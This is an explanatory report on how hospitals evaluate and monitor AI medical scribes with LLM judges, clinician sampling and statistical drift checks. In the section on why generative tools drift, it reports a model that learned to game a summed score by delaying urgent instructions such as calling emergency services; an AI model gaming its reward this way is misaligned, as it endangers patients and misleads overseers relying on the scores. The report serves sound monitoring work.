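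The single prompt also costs less, at about 5 cents a run compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But it returns only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can go straight to the allergy list. The pipeline is weak on added or altered content, with a paired score of 0.661 compared with 0.978 for the single prompt, so it would need a second judge to catch fabrications.

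When the team gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score, the judge recovered about a third of the pipeline's advantage. The rest came from requiring a separate answer for each fact.

Both methods failed when a note left out the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. For example, a penicillin allergy might be missing from the allergy list but appear in the plan as the reason for choosing another antibiotic. A pharmacist who checked only the allergy list would miss it.

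These results call for caution because the pipeline resembles the process that created the benchmark, which could favour it. However, a fact-listing method with different prompts got a similar paired score. A physician who did not know which method had produced which assessment also agreed with the pipeline on all ten notes where it differed from the best ordinary judge. But the physician was one of the paper's authors, who sell evaluation software. When the same physician regraded ten of the missing facts that the pipeline had labelled critical, only one seemed critical at first, and six did after the physician reviewed them again with more context.

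### What the flags would mean for 1,000 notes

The team's census of three commercial scribes found a verified omission in 87 of 565 notes, or about 154 in every 1,000. If the benchmark's rates held in a hospital, the pipeline would produce:

- 154 × 24.6% ≈ 38 correct flags
- 846 × 2.7% ≈ 23 wrong flags
- 154 − 38 = 116 missed omissions

A clinician would open 61 notes and find an omission in about 62% of them. The single prompt would flag 57 notes correctly and 52 wrongly, and miss 97 that have omissions. Because it does not name the missing fact, the clinician might have to read the transcript behind each of its 109 flags. This would take about 23 hours, compared with 210 hours for all 1,000 transcripts, at the earlier estimate of 12.6 minutes per transcript for a 20-minute visit.

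Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 real scribe notes from the census, of which 87 had a verified omission and 174 had no verified error. Detection rates were higher than on the benchmark, but false alarm rates rose much more. The table applies each pair of rates to 1,000 notes.

| Method and test notes | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
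| Pipeline, benchmark | 24.6% | 2.7% | 38 | 23 | 116 |
| Single prompt, benchmark | 36.9% | 6.2% | 57 | 52 | 97 |
| Pipeline, real notes | 51.7% | 22.4% | 80 | 190 | 74 |
| Single prompt, real notes | 85.1% | 44.2% | 131 | 374 | 23 |
| Single prompt, real notes, new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% | 50 | 44 | 104 |

Each flawed note in the benchmark omits one fact by design, but real notes omit more. The pipeline marked 2.0 facts as missing per real note, compared with 1.1 on the benchmark. Some flags counted as wrong may therefore be correct, because the census included only errors that survived a strict review. When the pipeline flagged a note with a verified omission, it identified the same missing fact as the census about three-quarters of the time.

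Lowering the single prompt's threshold brought its false-alarm rate back down to 5.2%. The team chose that threshold on the same notes they used to measure the rate, so the prompt may perform worse on new notes. At the original threshold, the rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes, so a hospital would need to set the threshold separately for each scribe it uses.

### Setting a threshold on local notes

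Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, offer a way to set thresholds with a known risk of missing errors. A hospital first labels the fabrications in a sample of its own AI summaries. A judge then gives every sentence a support score from 0 to 1, and the software flags sentences that score at or below a threshold. It uses the lowest threshold for which

(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of labelled summaries, R is the share of them with at least one unflagged fabrication, and α is the risk the hospital will accept. With 350 summaries and a limit of 15%, up to 51 of them may contain an unflagged fabrication, because (51 + 1) / 351 is 14.8% and one more would exceed the limit. The limit applies on average to summaries like those in the sample. It does not protect each group of patients separately, and it may fail if the hospital's documents change.

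The researchers tested CARE on five datasets labelled by a language model. It flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the fabrications. On the 46 documents that clinicians also labelled, it flagged 88% of the fabricated sentences they had found. Finding omissions required a separate threshold and much more reading. To surface about 90% of them, CARE had to highlight more than a quarter of the source text in two datasets. In the other three, which had longer documents, it had to highlight 62% to 72%, too much for a clinician to save much time.

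Three clinicians also completed 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. Without the flags, they marked 50.4% of the omissions. With the flags, the clinician or CARE marked 79.0%, and reviews took about 11 minutes either way. Clinicians themselves marked 60.3% when they had the flags, an increase that could be due to chance. In an automated recount, editing reduced omissions by a similar amount with and without the flags, so the study does not show that the flags led clinicians to correct more omissions.

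### Do other studies agree?

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness when language models judged answers to patients' medical questions. The study tested whether three models, given several scoring guides, could tell when an answer left out something the patient needed. The chance that a judge scored a complete answer above an incomplete one ranged from 49% to 66%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random. Worked examples and more detailed guides made the judges flag more answers but barely improved their ability to tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

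When an AI judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician noted a missing warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing warning about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. A study that compared only the verdicts would have counted this case as agreement.

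*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared a judge with two eye doctors on 640 items, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge and the senior doctor agreed on accuracy in 89.5% of cases. Chance would have produced about 50% agreement, so kappa was 0.79. For completeness, kappa was 0.44. Between the two doctors, kappa was 0.66 for accuracy and 0.57 for completeness. The judge therefore agreed with the senior doctor more than the junior doctor did on accuracy, but less on completeness. In another study, cited by Fox and colleagues, a judge of clinical notes responded about half as strongly to deletions as to altered text, across three languages.

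In contrast, *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) found that leading LLM judges were right only 52% of the time when checking mental health chatbots. SAC3, an existing detection method, caught none of the fabrications and 16% of the omissions. Fabrications may have been so much harder to catch there than in clinical notes because a chatbot's answer has no transcript to check it against, so a judge has to recognise an invented drug such as "Anxiolyze-500" from its own knowledge.

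Their solution is similar to fact-listing. They replaced the single open question with 15 narrower ratings, such as how much an answer hedges or contradicts itself, and trained a conventional classifier on the ratings. The classifier was better than the judges at finding both kinds of error.

### When two models make the same mistake

Adding a second judge helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two judges each miss a share m of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

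m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two judges each miss 40% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 16% of the errors. That share rises to 28% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same errors and the second judge adds nothing.

Asking the same model repeatedly comes close to that last case. The benchmark's eight judges gave the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time when the team reran them, which helps explain why voting helped so little. Different methods overlap less. The single prompt alone flagged flawed notes from 77 of the 112 consultations, and the two fact-listing methods together covered 84. Models from different companies can still fail on the same kind of note. The ordinary GPT and Gemini judges both did no better than chance when the note still contained a second mention of the missing fact.

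Shared mistakes can also mislead the people who set up a check. Bedi and colleagues used one GPT-5 model to label errors and a smaller one as the judge. When they deliberately added labelling mistakes that matched the judge's own, the share of documents with an unflagged fabrication reached 27% in one dataset, above the 15% limit. The software could not detect the problem because the labels and the judge were wrong about the same sentences. Having clinicians label the errors would avoid relying on two related models.

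Language models may also favour their own output. DeLucia and colleagues cite a 2023 study that documented this bias, along with a preference for longer answers. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* tested for a related bias by comparing an AI judge with a physician who rated diagnoses without knowing whether they came from AI or a person. The two agreed in 96.5% of 200 cases. The judge showed no sign of favouring either source in the 37 patients who had a diagnosis from each, but that sample is too small to rule out a modest bias. If the vendor discloses which foundation model the scribe uses, a hospital could choose a judge from a different developer.

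### Errors already in the transcript or record

An LLM judge reading the transcript can't catch a drug name that speech recognition got wrong, and neither can a doctor. Similarly, a checker like VeriFact, which compares text with the hospital's record, can't catch an error if the record still lists a tablet that the patient stopped taking last year.

Fact-listing can make such errors look more certain. The first version of the benchmark's listing prompt left serious mistakes in the fact lists for 19 of 57 recorded British consultations, partly because it turned garbled audio into definite facts. The team revised the prompt to preserve uncertainty, then discarded the 4 lists that still had serious mistakes. A hospital that skipped these steps could flag good notes for leaving out things nobody said.

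Judges can also reject true statements. If a doctor adds something to the note that she saw but did not say aloud, a strict judge will flag it as a fabrication. To find errors that can't be detected from the transcript, someone has to compare at least a sample of notes with the audio, or ask the clinician who was there.

### How clinicians validate a judge

Clinicians validate a judge by labelling a sample of outputs and comparing their labels with the judge's. They first need to agree on what counts as an error. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), by researchers at a documentation vendor, argues that many disagreements between judges and clinicians arise because they use different criteria. In another vendor's study, cited by Fox and colleagues, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

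An AI judge can agree closely with physicians when the categories are clear. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared how physicians and an AI judge sorted real exchanges between surgical patients and an AI into four categories. They agreed on 93.1% of the exchanges, with a kappa of 0.852.

Clinicians should not see the judge's verdict before giving their own, or they may follow it. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, three radiologists independently reviewed 1,200 of the 12,000 answers that a judge had scored, without seeing its scores. A panel of four radiologists, who could see the judge's reasons, then settled the disagreements. Those reasons may have swayed the panel, so agreement from the blind stage is better evidence than the panel's final ruling.

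The sample also has to contain enough errors. In the mental health data, only 87 of 4,418 answers contained a fabrication. At that rate, a clinician who read 1,000 answers would find about 20. If the judge caught 16 of those 20, its measured detection rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Planting errors provides more cases with less reading, but the tests on real scribe notes show that results on planted errors can differ greatly from results in use.

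*Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* argues that a judge's scores should inform decisions only if the judge agrees with experts under the conditions in which it will be used. Agreement may change with the task, the model, the prompt or the criteria. A hospital that validates a judge on one scribe's primary care notes would therefore need to repeat the validation before using the judge on another scribe's notes or on discharge summaries, and again whenever the judge's model changes.

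## How can a hospital tell whether a tool is getting worse?

A hospital can have clinicians check a random sample of a tool's outputs at regular intervals and compare the error rates. Clinicians need to check about 1,140 notes in each period to detect a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of notes with serious errors. An accurate LLM judge can reduce that number, but the fact-listing pipeline from the August 2026 benchmark misses too many omissions to help much.

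*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

### How many notes to check

The figure of 1,140 comes from a standard formula for comparing two rates:

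n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n is the number of notes in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after the change. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (the power of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The last column of the table assumes a clinician reads the full transcript behind each note, at the earlier estimate of 12.6 minutes for a 20-minute visit.

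| Serious errors rise from 2% to | Notes in each period | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,820 | 800 hours |
| 4% | 1,140 | 240 hours |
| 6% | 370 | 78 hours |
| 8% | 200 | 43 hours |

A health system that writes a million notes a year needs to check almost the same number of notes as one that writes 50,000, so large systems can check a much smaller share of their notes. A practice that writes 1,000 notes a month would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%, even if it checked every note.

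Small samples can also make a tool look safer than it is. By the 3/n rule, a clinician who finds no serious errors in 300 notes can only conclude that the true rate is probably below about 1%. In a system that produces a million notes a year, up to about 10,000 could still contain a serious error.

In a random sample, every note has the same chance of selection, which is hard to achieve if doctors choose which notes to review. In the California pilot by Taylor and colleagues, the hospital asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, ten on each of two days. The median physician rated 11, and the final sample was 356 of 7,545 notes. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and some responded more than others, so the sample may not represent the other notes. Of the 356 notes, 19 had serious errors. Even if the sample had been random, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere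 from 3.4% to 8.2%.

In the pilot, however, physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter a rating because they relied on their memory of the visit. At that pace, 1,140 ratings would take 12 hours instead of 240, but the reviewers would miss whatever they had forgotten. A hospital could use this quick review for most of its sample and have someone read the transcripts for a smaller part.

### Why flagged notes alone give the wrong rate

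A hospital that reviews only the notes an LLM judge flags can miss most of the notes with omissions. If 15.4% of a scribe's notes have an omission, as in the earlier example, the fact-listing pipeline (24.6% detection, 2.7% false alarms) would flag 607 of every 10,000 notes. The 9,393 unflagged notes would include 1,161 with omissions.

A clinician who read only the flagged notes would find an omission in 62% of them, or 3.8% of all notes, and neither figure is close to 15.4%.

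Suppose the clinician instead reads 300 random notes from each group. She would find omissions in about 62.4% of the flagged notes and 12.4% of the unflagged ones. The hospital then weights each result by the size of its group:

6.07% × 62.4% + 93.93% × 12.4% = 15.4%

Without the weights, the estimated rate from the 600 notes would be 37%. A hospital can use the same method to check more of the notes where an error would do the most harm, such as those from visits with a new prescription. The hospital has to know each group's share of all notes and review some notes from every group.

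Reviewing only flagged notes is even riskier for spotting trends. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 benchmark notes in which a missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere. If a software update made that error more common, the number of flags would barely change. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, give the example of a scribe that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and a judge that passes the note because it has no criterion for follow-up instructions. They recommend that clinicians who can't see the judge's verdict review a random sample of unflagged outputs. They would also sample cases where the clinician and the judge agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

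### Correcting the judge's count

If a hospital knows how often its judge is wrong, it can estimate the true error rate from the judge's flags. Some flags come from flawed notes and some from sound ones:

flag rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

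*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). When the pipeline flags 6.07% of notes, its benchmark rates give (6.07 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7), or 15.4%.

How well a hospital can tell whether a tool is getting worse depends heavily on the monitoring pipeline's false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues estimated that rate from only 112 clean notes. The pipeline wrongly flagged three of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9% to 7.6%.

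| False-alarm rate | Corrected omission rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 21.8% |
| 2.7% | 15.4% |
| 5% | 5.5% |
| 7.6% | −9.0% |

If the false alarm rate is really 5%, the same number of flags implies that about one note in 18 has an omission, rather than one in six or seven. If the rate is 7.6%, the calculation gives an impossible result.

The correction divides by the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close together. For the pipeline they are 21.9 points apart, so an error of one point in the flag rate shifts the result by 4.6 points. The correction can also produce impossible results, such as rates below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) audited AI recommendations for items that did not exist in a catalogue. Its film data had only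 three examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates for that data were negative.

The two rates must also be measured on the kind of notes the hospital is monitoring. On real scribe notes, the pipeline detected 51.7% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 22.4% of the others, so it would flag about 27% of all notes. A hospital that corrected this figure with the benchmark rates would estimate that 111% of its notes had an omission.

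*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. With 10,000 judged notes and the benchmark's 293 flawed and 112 clean notes, the formula puts the share of flawed notes between 0% and about 26%. More than 90% of the uncertainty comes from the 112 clean notes, so running the judge on a million notes would barely narrow the range. The hospital would do better to have clinicians label more clean notes.

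The hospital might get an even narrower range without the judge. If clinicians read 405 random notes, as many as in the benchmark, and found omissions in 15.4% of them, the range would be about 12% to 19%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on a chatbot benchmark and found that human review alone was more precise than any of the judges with the correction, for the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, even a small model was accurate enough to be worth using. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on flawed and sound outputs must classify about 96% of them correctly before it helps measure an error rate of 5%.

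### Combining clinicians' labels with the judge's scores

Prediction-powered inference is a safer way to use a weak judge. It combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. In its simplest form:

estimate = judge's flag rate in all notes + (clinicians' error rate in the sample − judge's flag rate in the sample)

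Suppose the judge flags 6.07% of 10,000 notes. Clinicians read a random 500 of them and find omissions in 80 (16.0%), while the judge flagged 33 of the same 500 (6.6%). The estimated omission rate is 6.07 + (16.0 − 6.6), or about 15.5%. This is lower than the clinicians' 16.0% because the judge flagged a slightly larger share of the sample than of all 10,000 notes, so the sample probably contained slightly more omissions too.

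The hospital does not need to know the judge's detection or false-alarm rate, because the clinicians' labels correct the judge's mistakes. But the gain in precision still depends on how accurate the judge is. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to weaker judges. With PPI++ and a very large number of judged notes, 500 clinician labels would be as informative as about 560 labels without a judge if the pipeline were the judge, and as about 1,065 if the judge had 80% detection and 5% false alarms.

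The labelled sample can be a small share of the total. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank AI models on three sets of exam questions. With 5% of the items labelled, its intervals contained the true value 89% to 95% of the time. The test did not include clinical notes, and experts disagree more about how to label those.

Prediction-powered inference needs recent labels from clinicians. Suppose a hospital keeps using the labels above after the share of notes with omissions has risen from 15.4% to 30%. The judge's flags would rise only from about 6.1% to 9.3%, and prediction-powered inference with the old labels would put the new rate at about 19%, missing most of the increase. The correction formula would give 30%, provided that the judge's detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. Prediction-powered inference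 gives steadier results when a hospital can label a fresh random sample each period. A hospital that labels notes only once a year could use the correction formula between samples, if its judge is accurate enough.

### Checking month after month

Each new test is another chance of a false alarm. If a hospital tests for a change every month with a 5% false-alarm risk per test, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Testing after every new observation raises the risk further. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common industry practice of repeating a standard test on the most recent scores. This practice raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

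Control charts, which come from factory quality control, reduce this problem by setting a wider limit. The hospital plots the error rate for each period and investigates if a point is more than three standard errors above the usual rate:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With a usual error rate of 2% and 1,140 notes a month, the limit is 3.2%, and a rise in the true rate to 4% would probably cross it in the first month. With 200 notes a month, the limit is 5%, or ten errors, and the same rise would reach it in only about 28% of months.

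A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at detecting small, lasting changes because it adds up the excess from one period to the next:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + errors this month − k)

A hospital that expects four errors in 200 notes and wants to detect a rise to eight could set k at six, halfway between them. If it then finds seven, nine and eight errors in three successive months, the running total of errors above k goes from one to four to six. With an alarm level of five, the chart would signal in the third month, although no month reached ten errors. A lower alarm level would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms.

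Such methods have been used to monitor surgeons, with adjustments for how ill their patients were. Abou Mrad and colleagues also mention a related test that researchers applied retrospectively to deaths among child heart patients in Bristol and among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of those in his care. They propose using both methods to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited notes, but they have not tested the idea.

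Li uses a method that allows testing after every observation. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a number based on each new result. If nothing has changed, those numbers average no more than 1, so the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A hospital that sets its alarm at 20 can therefore check as often as it likes without increasing that limit on the risk of a false alarm.

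### Did the tool change, or the judge?

A judge is also software that its maker can update. If the number of flags doubles in June, the scribe may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. In the census by Fox and colleagues, a more lenient instruction made the same model confirm more than eight times as many errors.

Li's solution is to have the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of outputs that people have already labelled. Since neither the outputs nor the labels change, a shift in the scores can only come from the judge. In Li's experiments, the method correctly identified an unannounced switch to another version of the judge's model in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, the method attributed the shift to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. These tests used chatbot answers. A repeat with text summaries gave similar or better results, but neither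 set of tests used clinical notes.

A fixed set of old examples can't show whether the judge still works on current patients. A judge might score last year's primary care notes exactly as before but do badly on notes from a new cancer clinic. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend pairing the fixed set with clinicians' review of new cases.

A hospital can re-benchmark an AI scribe by running it again on stored recordings. If the new drafts are worse than the old ones, the scribe has changed. If they are just as good but live notes have deteriorated, the hospital should check for changes in the patients, the microphones or the way clinicians use the tool. The scribe can produce different drafts from the same recording by chance, so the comparison needs many recordings.

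### Edits, complaints and overrides

Hospitals also have signals that cost almost nothing to collect. Each one has more than one explanation.

| Signal | A rise could mean | It could also mean |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed in drafts | The drafts are worse | New users prefer a different style |
| Drafts signed without edits | The drafts are better | Doctors have stopped reading closely |
| Complaints | The tool makes more errors | More people use it, or reporting is easier |
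| Overrides of advice | The advice is worse | The software shows good advice at a bad moment |

Edit rates differ more between doctors than they are likely to shift when a tool's quality changes. In the California pilot, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If a few heavy editors joined or left, the hospital's overall rate could move without any change in the scribe.

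Doctors may edit a draft heavily even when they find no errors in it. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet in the notes with editing data, they changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice. They may have been rewriting accurate notes in their own style. Editing also doesn't prove careful review, since many physicians in the message simulation edited a flawed draft and left the error in.

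Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, because a change in either could be an early sign that doctors are reviewing less carefully. Comparing each doctor's edit rate with her own past rate can make the signal more useful, but the hospital may need the vendor's cooperation to do this. In the pilot, the vendor calculated the edit rate and, because of technical problems, could supply it for only 960 of the 7,545 notes.

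Abridge uses clinicians' star ratings, error reports, edits and follow-up questions to its decision-support tool. It also runs LLM judges on live notes to guard against drift. Ratings and reports can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, but they come only from people who noticed something wrong, so a doctor who doesn't realise that an allergy is missing won't report it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) argues that hospitals can't rely on user complaints and after-the-fact audits alone to monitor quality.

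Override rates are similarly ambiguous. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a chapter of a governance handbook, says that frequent overrides may mean either that a tool is inaccurate or that it presents accurate advice poorly. A low rate doesn't by itself show that a tool is accurate, because clinicians in the experiments often accepted wrong advice. These signals are most useful for deciding where to look. For example, if edits in one clinic double in a week, the hospital can draw an extra random sample there.

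### Why generative tools drift

A conventional prediction model usually gets worse because conditions no longer match its training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between the inputs and the right answer changes.

Both can affect generative tools. A scribe that worked well in quiet consulting rooms may do worse when the hospital extends it to a noisy emergency department or to visits with an interpreter. A decision-support tool may keep giving advice that was correct until a new guideline replaced it. The handbook also includes failures in the data supply. For example, if the hospital reorganises its record system, a scribe that reads the medication list may receive an empty field and write that the patient takes no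 medicines.

Generative tools can also change while the patients and the hospital stay the same. The vendor may switch to a new foundation model, reword the standing instructions or alter the search that finds medical literature. The hospital may not hear about these changes, and if another company runs the foundation model, the vendor may not hear about changes to it either.

A software update usually produces a different pattern of errors from gradual drift. The effects of a shift in the patient population tend to appear slowly, and in some clinics before others. A new foundation model can affect every user on the day it takes effect, while a reworded instruction may affect only one type of note. A hospital that records the software version with each note can check whether errors jumped after an update.

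Without version numbers, a hospital can watch for indirect signs that the model has changed. Kellogg and colleagues suggest tracking how much text the model processes per request and how long it takes to respond, since a sudden change in either may mean the model is behaving differently. Average note length and the share of notes with an allergy section would be just as easy to track. None of these measures shows whether the notes have become better or worse, but a sudden change in any of them is a good reason to hold the next clinical review sooner.

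Efforts to improve a tool can also cause drift. Vendors may try many versions of a prompt and keep the one that an LLM judge scores highest. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that this favours versions whose errors the judge overlooks, so scores may keep rising while the notes get worse. In one study they cite, researchers trained a model for medical consultations on a score that added up separate criteria. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra advice. By doctors' criteria that the training had not used, its answers were less appropriate than before this training. A hospital could miss this kind of decline if it monitors its scribe with the same judge the vendor used to tune it.

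### Monitoring shared skills instead of single tasks

A large hospital may use language models for hundreds of tasks, and it can't have clinicians read 1,140 outputs a month for each. In 2025 Kellogg and colleagues proposed capability-based monitoring, which groups tools by the skill they use. They list eight groups, including summarising, translating, answering clinical questions and refusing unsafe requests. A hospital would combine results for all tools that use the same underlying model for the same skill. It would then track missing information in discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions on one chart.

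The proposal's main advantage is that it can reveal a fault too rare to notice in any one task. In one hypothetical case, an unusual fragment of text repeated many times in a patient's record makes the model produce biased language. Staff find the fault in one tool, confirm by simulation that the other tools share it, and filter the input for all of them.

This example shows when it helps to combine results from several tools. Suppose a hospital has three summarising tools, serious errors normally affect 2% of outputs, and clinicians check 380 outputs from each tool in every period. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting a rise in the error rate when the hospital tests each tool separately or tests all 1,140 outputs together. The overall false-alarm risk is 5% either way.

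| What happens | Tested separately | Tested together |
|---|---|---|
| All three tools rise to 4% | 52% | 80% |
| One tool rises to 4% | 22% | 18% |
| One tool rises to 8% | 92% | 80% |

Combining the results from all tools is clearly better when a fault affects every tool, as a bad update to a shared foundation model might. It is somewhat worse when only one tool has the fault, because the other tools' sound outputs dilute the flawed ones, and more tools mean more dilution. With ten tools and 380 outputs from each, a hospital would have about an 85% chance of detecting a rise to 8% in one tool if it tested them separately, and about a 41% chance if it tested them together.

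In Li's experiments, too, a monitor that combined all topics never detected a mild drop in quality on a single topic, even when the more expensive judge scored 30% of the outputs. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop at the same cost.

A hospital can analyse the same clinician-checked sample both ways, but it would need to divide its false-alarm risk between the two analyses, which makes each a little less sensitive.

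Kellogg and colleagues support the proposal with hypothetical cases and report no trial of it. They acknowledge that the list of skills is incomplete and that many of the quality measures still need human review. Two tools that share a model can fail for different reasons, so a fix for one may not work for the other. The hospital also has to know which foundation model each product uses, and vendors don't always disclose this.

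They also make an exception for very high-risk tools, such as those that recommend treatment without a clinician's review. These tools would still need their own monitoring. The same reasoning applies to a tool with few users. If a scribe for a small children's cancer unit began recording wrong doses, its notes would barely affect a hospital-wide chart, and clinicians would have to check most of the notes to find the problem.

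## Who runs the monitoring, and what happens after an alert?

Most published results from monitoring with real patients come from hospitals, which usually depend on the tool's maker to fix the problems they find. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a split in which the maker tracks drift and technical stability, and the hospital checks whether the tool is safe in its own clinics. But few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring, according to AMIA's *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, the outline of a panel at a medical informatics conference.

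### What four programmes check

Clinicians' comments are the cheapest source of information. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, left in the Abridge app over 16 months. The physicians commented on 467 of 50,123 visits (0.93%). Only 55 of the 470 physicians left any comment, and one of them wrote 151. Of the 390 comments related to safety, the largest group (72) concerned mistakes about medication, such as a wrong dose or a misspelled drug name.

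Physicians can correct an error without reporting it, so the low comment rate doesn't show that the other notes were sound. When the University of California, Davis, asked its physicians to rate drafts, Taylor and colleagues recorded a concern about 32% of the drafts.

Greene, *Quality assurance informs large-scale use of ambient AI clinical documentation*, describes a ten-week pilot of an AI scribe that Kaiser Permanente ran in early 2024, before a rollout to 40 hospitals and 600 medical offices. More than 1,000 physicians used the scribe in 63,000 visits. Two members of the quality team read over 3,600 comments, about one for every 18 visits, and the vendor made changes during the pilot in response. Physicians rated 14% of the visits, and 78% of those ratings were four or five stars out of five. In a separate questionnaire, thoroughness got the lowest marks. The source is Kaiser Permanente's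 own summary of an article in the journal NEJM AI. It reports that monitoring continues but gives no later results.

Stanford also checks outputs directly. Its tool, ChatEHR, answers clinicians' questions about a patient's chart and performs seven fixed tasks, such as identifying patients who may qualify for hospice care. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team creates a test set with clinicians' answers for each fixed task and reruns it whenever the underlying model changes. Clinicians also record whether they agree with the tool's suggestions, and 81% of their feedback on the hospice task was positive.

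Clinicians can ask ChatEHR anything, so no fixed test set can cover their questions. Stanford instead used software to check the summaries in a 10% sample of sessions from September to December 2025 against the patients' records. The 719 summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported statements each, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one. The method is adapted from VeriFact, so it doesn't count omissions, and the software may have misjudged some statements. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, two thirds of it positive.

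The fourth programme belongs to Canvas Medical, a scribe maker whose staff wrote *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*. The company ran seven versions of its scribe on 823 test cases, for about $3,600 per version. The median score rose from 84% to 95%. Most of the gain came when the company moved to newer foundation models. Earlier prompt changes had made little difference.

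Canvas Medical also reports that the share of users' comments about errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, and presents this as evidence of improvement. There were only 107 comments in total, and the company doesn't report how many visits they came from. The share could have fallen because satisfied users began to comment more.

### From a flag to a decision

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) reports that each tool's monitoring plan at Stanford specifies who must act when a measure changes and what they should do. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) includes a procedure for individual errors published by Duke Health in North Carolina, but doesn't report how many errors Duke has handled or how quickly.

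In the earlier example of the woman with dizziness, the scribe's draft lists a blood pressure tablet that she has stopped taking, the doctor signs it, and an LLM judge flags the note overnight. Someone first has to compare the flagged sentence with the transcript, because many flags are wrong.

If the error is real, a staff member files a safety report. Duke added an AI flag to its ordinary reporting system so that staff don't need to learn a second one. The flag brings in a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team, who work with the two people responsible for the tool, one clinical and one technical. The reviewer records the cause, severity and potential for harm, even if nobody was hurt. Duke's severity categories include harm, mitigated harm and near miss. This case might be a near miss if the pharmacy has not yet renewed the tablet, and harm if the patient took it and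 fainted. Duke escalates severe events to the leaders of its AI governance programme.

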